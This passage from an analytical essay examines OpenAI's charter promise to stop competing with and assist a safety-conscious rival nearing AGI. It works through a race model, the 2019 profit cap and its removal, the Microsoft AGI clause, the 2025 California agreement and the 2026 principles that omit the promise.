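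The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To decide whether a rival was close to this, OpenAI would have to forecast the rival's progress while knowing only part of its research. OpenAI would have to stop if it put the rival's chance of success at 55% but could carry on if it put it at 45%, and no outsider could prove the estimate wrong.

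The charter doesn't specify who would judge whether the promise applies, so OpenAI's own directors would have to decide that their company should stop competing. It also doesn't define stopping or assisting. OpenAI could share safety research, lend the other project its engineers, give it computing power or hand over model weights. It could end its frontier training but keep selling ChatGPT, or it could shut down its business.

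### How the clause could slow a race

The race model shows why it might help for a trailing company to drop out. Suppose a leading company is 0.2 ahead of OpenAI in capability and 0.4 ahead of a third company, and enmity is 0.5. While OpenAI is racing, the leader's safety is 0.4. If OpenAI stops, the third company becomes the leader's closest rival, and the leader's safety rises to 0.8. If OpenAI's help also adds 0.1 to the leader's capability, the lead grows to 0.5, equal to the enmity, and the leader can choose complete safety.

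OpenAI would improve safety much less by stopping if several companies were close together in the race. If the third company were 0.22 behind the leader, OpenAI's stopping would raise safety only from 0.40 to 0.44.

The clause might also make a leading project more careful in advance, since OpenAI promises to help only a safety-conscious project. The promise would be an incentive if the help were valuable and the leading project believed it would come.

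A larger weakness is that the clause applies only if another project gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. If OpenAI and another lab expect to finish within the same few months, neither is clearly first, and OpenAI can keep racing. But close races are the most dangerous kind in the model. With a lead of 0.02 and the same enmity, the leader's safety is 0.04. The clause is most likely to apply when the leader is well ahead and has some room to be careful without OpenAI's help.

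### Nothing for the people who would have to stop

Most sharing deals pay the loser, but under OpenAI's clause the loser would work for the winner with no promise of money, shares or votes in return.

Take the earlier laggard with a 30% chance of winning a prize worth 100, whose restraint cut the risk of disaster from 20% to 5%. If it cared only about its own winnings, it would race, because stopping under this clause would bring it nothing. A laggard that also valued a careful rival's success at v would stop if

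0.95v > 0.8 × (30 + 0.7v), or in other words v > 62

So OpenAI would have to value a rival's success at least 62% as much as its own. That should be easy for a nonprofit that believed in the charter, but it would not be easy for an investor who owned shares only in OpenAI or an employee whose savings were in those shares.

When OpenAI began raising money from investors, it dealt with this conflict by requiring investors and employees to sign agreements that put the charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake" (OpenAI, 2019). The paperwork began with warnings in large purple boxes. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organization even if its investors received nothing.

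These signatures would have made it hard for an investor to sue if OpenAI helped a rival. But they gave nobody a reason to cooperate, and employees could still leave. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board fired Altman, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him (Fortune, 2026). During those few days, the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic. The talks failed, but they are probably the closest OpenAI has come to carrying out the clause.

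Many employees were loyal to Altman or angry that the board had explained so little, and many were waiting for a share sale that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. They weren't reacting to the clause, but the episode suggests that a board that ordered OpenAI to stop competing might soon have no staff left to assist another project.

A case-by-case agreement could give OpenAI's staff and investors shares in the leading project, which would make stopping far easier for them to accept. But OpenAI would be in a weak negotiating position, because a leader that trusted the charter would see little need to pay for help OpenAI had already promised.

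### The 2019 profit cap

OpenAI expected to spend billions of dollars on computing power, more than it could raise as a charity. In March 2019 it created what it called a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could take money from investors but limited their returns.

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which would reach the cap after returning $1 billion. Anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Employees' returns were also limited. OpenAI expected that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed investors and employees, so most of the gains would go to the nonprofit.

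The hundredfold cap applied only to the first round of investment. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor, including Microsoft, which was not in the first round, according to Fortune (2019). According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to "single digits", apparently for new investments.

The post also cites press reports that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of ten times the original investment would exceed sixty times after ten years. An investment that gained less than 20% a year might never reach its cap, so only very rapid growth would send money to the nonprofit.

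### Which incentives the cap changed

A cap makes investors less interested in taking large risks for very large profits. Suppose OpenAI's investors can receive at most $100 billion in total. A cautious plan has a 90% chance of earning that amount, while a reckless plan has a 50% chance of earning $1 trillion, and either plan earns nothing if it fails. Without a cap, the reckless plan is worth $500 billion on average and the cautious one $90 billion. With the cap, investors can expect only $50 billion from the reckless plan, so they prefer the cautious one.

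The nonprofit, by contrast, has a financial reason to prefer the reckless plan, which gives it an average of $450 billion, while the cautious plan gives it nothing. The cap therefore works as a safety measure only if the nonprofit's directors care more about its mission than its budget. OpenAI tried to protect their judgment by letting only a minority of them hold financial stakes and barring those with stakes from voting when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

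OpenAI's profit cap did not make losing the race more tolerable for other companies, because any profit above the cap went to OpenAI's nonprofit and the losing companies got nothing. A windfall clause that pays only the public has the same limitation.

Investors whose returns were far below their caps also had good reason to want rapid growth, so for the first few years the cap changed little about what OpenAI's backers wanted.

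### How the cap ended

By 2025, returns large enough to reach the cap had become more plausible. If an investor bought in when OpenAI was worth $2 billion and their percentage stake later halved as the company sold more shares, their investment would have grown 125-fold at a valuation of $500 billion, more than the first-round cap allowed.

Newer investors had also gained leverage over OpenAI. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, those in the last two funding rounds could reportedly demand back $26.6 billion, plus interest, unless OpenAI ended its nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would keep the nonprofit in control after all but remove the profit cap.

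Altman gave several reasons. According to Fortune (2025), he told reporters that demand for AI tools was much higher than OpenAI had expected, and that a more ordinary structure would make it easier to raise money and buy other companies. In a letter to employees, he wrote that the cap had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", which he no longer expected.

That last argument is weaker than it looks. If many companies share the market, none will earn a windfall, and a high cap will cost investors very little. The cap matters most if OpenAI does become dominant, which could happen despite Altman's forecast. His argument about raising money was stronger, because investors could choose rivals that had no cap. O'Keefe and colleagues expected the same disadvantage for a company that signed a windfall clause alone.

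OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Employees and investors, including Microsoft, held the rest. All shareholders now own the same ordinary stock, whose value is not capped.

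The table shows what the nonprofit gave up and gained. OpenAI has not published the total its investors and employees could have received under their caps, so the table uses an assumed total of $1 trillion.

| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | About $350 billion |
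| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

With ordinary stock, the Foundation does better than under the profit cap if OpenAI becomes merely a very successful company, but much worse if OpenAI earns the kind of fortune that the cap was meant to share.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in 2040. OpenAI would then be worth at least $5 trillion, so the warrant would return some of what the Foundation lost in the most extreme outcomes. OpenAI says the extra equity would be "significant", without giving an amount.

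In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair emphasized that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation would now have "major resources before AGI arrives" (Taylor, 2025). This is an advantage, because a distant claim on profits can't pay for medical research or defenses against AI misuse today. But the Foundation has been slow to use these resources. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, less than 1% of a stake that Not For Private Gain valued at close to $200 billion by September.

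The end of the cap bears out the worry that a company bound by a windfall clause can negotiate away its obligation if it has influence over the body that distributes the money. OpenAI's nonprofit was entitled to the excess profits, and its board unanimously approved the exchange. Independent advisers reviewed the terms, which also had to satisfy two state attorneys general, but no one who might have received the money had a vote.

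### Microsoft and the meaning of AGI

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained another promise that depended on AGI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, it became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. OpenAI would withhold AGI itself from Microsoft, its largest backer, so that commercial obligations could not determine how OpenAI used the most powerful systems.

Once billions of dollars depended on what counted as AGI, OpenAI and Microsoft needed a clearer definition than the charter's. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the definition changed. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate the maximum total profits that OpenAI's earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion. Under this definition, Microsoft could hardly lose its rights before OpenAI was able to pay it in full.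 A system that outperformed people at most work would also count as AGI under the charter but might not under the contract.

The arrangement gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any announcement of AGI. The agreement also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, and allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own (OpenAI, 2025). Reaching AGI would therefore no longer end Microsoft's access to the models, although ending that access had been the main purpose of the original restriction.

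On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that these payments are 20% of revenue and describes the quoted wording as an apparent reference to the AGI clause. Willison concludes that the clause is dead.

This history is discouraging for any deal that pays out when somebody reaches AGI. Two companies with good lawyers and a strong interest in a workable trigger tried a profit figure, then a panel, and finally preferred to have no trigger. The stop-and-assist clause has a vaguer trigger. OpenAI has never publicly tried to make it more precise, and no other company had a contract that required OpenAI to do so.

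The clause might be slightly easier to carry out now that Microsoft's license is non-exclusive. Giving models to another lab could have conflicted with Microsoft's earlier exclusive rights.

### What OpenAI agreed with California

The restructuring needed acceptance from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI agreed to in return for his not objecting. The agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute.

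One paragraph requires the new company, a public benefit corporation (PBC), to publish the charter, and describes the charter's contents as "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain reads this as a duty to adopt the charter. OpenAI could reply that it agreed only to publish the charter, and that the quoted words describe it without adding a duty to obey it.

The company used to be more strongly tied to the charter. In 2019 OpenAI described advancing the charter's aims as the company's primary fiduciary obligation, the strictest kind of legal duty. The California agreement contains nothing that strong about the charter.

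It is also unclear whether OpenAI may edit the charter. The agreement refers to the charter by its web address and doesn't expressly freeze the wording. OpenAI has to give 21 days' notice before it changes the company's mission or gives up the nonprofit's control, but the notice requirement doesn't mention the charter. If OpenAI deleted the stop-and-assist clause, the attorney general could object, but he might learn of it only afterward.

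Another paragraph, which could matter more, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The directors could therefore help a rival even if doing so made OpenAI's shares worthless, as long as helping counts as a safety issue. If it counts as a business decision, they would have to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' losses. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never said publicly how broadly it interprets "safety and security".

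Most of the people who would make this decision have responsibilities to both the Foundation and the company. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics wrote a year after the agreement, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The committee can halt the release of a model, and Kolter testified in court that it had formally requested delays twice and met no pushback. Delaying a product is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning the race, but these delays are some evidence that the nonprofit's remaining powers are real.

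### The 2026 principles leave the clause out

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of what guides its work. It lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, but doesn't mention stopping work to help a rival. A news report carried by index.vn called the change in OpenAI's position on competition "a 180-degree shift" from the 2018 charter.

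The nearest equivalent is Altman's prediction that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This is weaker because it doesn't commit OpenAI to doing so. But unlike the old clause, it would also cover two labs that were level with each other, which could both pause over a shared danger without having to decide which was ahead.

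The Decoder noted that OpenAI reserves the right to change course under its principle of adaptability. Altman also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about "when, how, and why" its principles change. If OpenAI has dropped the clause, it has not kept that promise, because the new document neither withdraws the charter nor explains why the clause is missing. By June, OpenAI (2026) was telling policymakers that the five principles guided its work.

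In September 2026, the campaign Not For Private Gain found the charter still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact, and OpenAI does not appear to have withdrawn it since. The campaign asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on its mission, due around the end of October, to confirm that it still stood by the clause and describe how it had prepared to carry it out.

### Has OpenAI broken its promise?

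The argument that the trigger has already been met rests partly on Altman's own forecasts. Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which he said he expected that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have, for internal use, a system he would call AGI. If OpenAI is that close, Anthropic, which is at about the same level, must have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic also has a good claim to be safety-conscious, so on this reading OpenAI should already have stopped competing with it.

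The words "before we do" give OpenAI a fairly strong answer, because if the two labs are level, Anthropic has not come close first. The two-year figure is only an example of what a future agreement might say. OpenAI could add that Anthropic isn't careful enough. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model over safety concerns, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But the pause was short, and OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, ten days after announcing the new precautions.

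Critics can make a better case that OpenAI has abandoned the spirit of the clause. In late 2022 Altman heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot and told employees to rush out a competing product, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. The clause didn't apply, because nobody was close to AGI, but OpenAI was racing the rival with perhaps the best claim to its help.

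Some critics also cite changes to OpenAI's mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, connects the removal of "safely" to the restructuring. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traces the removal to the 2024 version, which shortened the statement to one sentence. The removal is weaker evidence, because the charter still commits OpenAI to building safe AGI and the California agreement gives safety some legal protection.

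OpenAI's best defense is that its view of the danger has changed. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". If the worst outcome is one company with a decisive advantage, the leader's strongest rival would be wrong to stop competing and help it. The charter also commits OpenAI to avoiding uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", which is in tension with its promise to stop and assist.

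This is a reasonable position, and people with no stake in OpenAI hold it too. It is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep competing, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI's charter still contains the opposite promise. The published wording would make it hard to prove that OpenAI has broken that promise, but after the 2026 statements it is just as hard to believe that OpenAI plans to keep it.

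### Who could hold OpenAI to its word

| Promise | Legal form | Who could enforce it | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop competing with a careful leader and assist it | Public charter | No rival, and an attorney general only on a broad reading of the 2025 agreements | Published, but missing from the 2026 principles |
| Put the charter ahead of investors' returns | Signed agreements with investors and staff | The nonprofit, if an investor objected | The 2025 rules put the mission first only on safety and security |
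| Cap investors' profits | Contracts with investors | The nonprofit | Gone since October 2025 |
| Withhold AGI from Microsoft | Contract with Microsoft | OpenAI | Gone in stages by April 2026 |
| Publish the charter | Agreement with California | The attorney general, in court | In force |
| Follow the five principles | Blog post | Nobody | Current |

OpenAI's profit cap and the Microsoft clause were legally binding, but both ended once the parties agreed to different terms. Each change needed the other side's consent, and the nonprofit received stock worth $130 billion when its claim to the excess profits ended. By contrast, OpenAI could leave the stop-and-assist clause out of its new principles without asking or paying anyone.

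A rival could rely on the clause only if it had a contract with OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, could each promise to assist the other, name a panel to decide when one of them was clearly ahead, and give the one that stopped a fixed share of the other's profits. That share would give OpenAI's investors and employees a reason to accept a decision that Anthropic was ahead. Like other profit-sharing deals between rivals, the contract would probably need an antitrust exemption.
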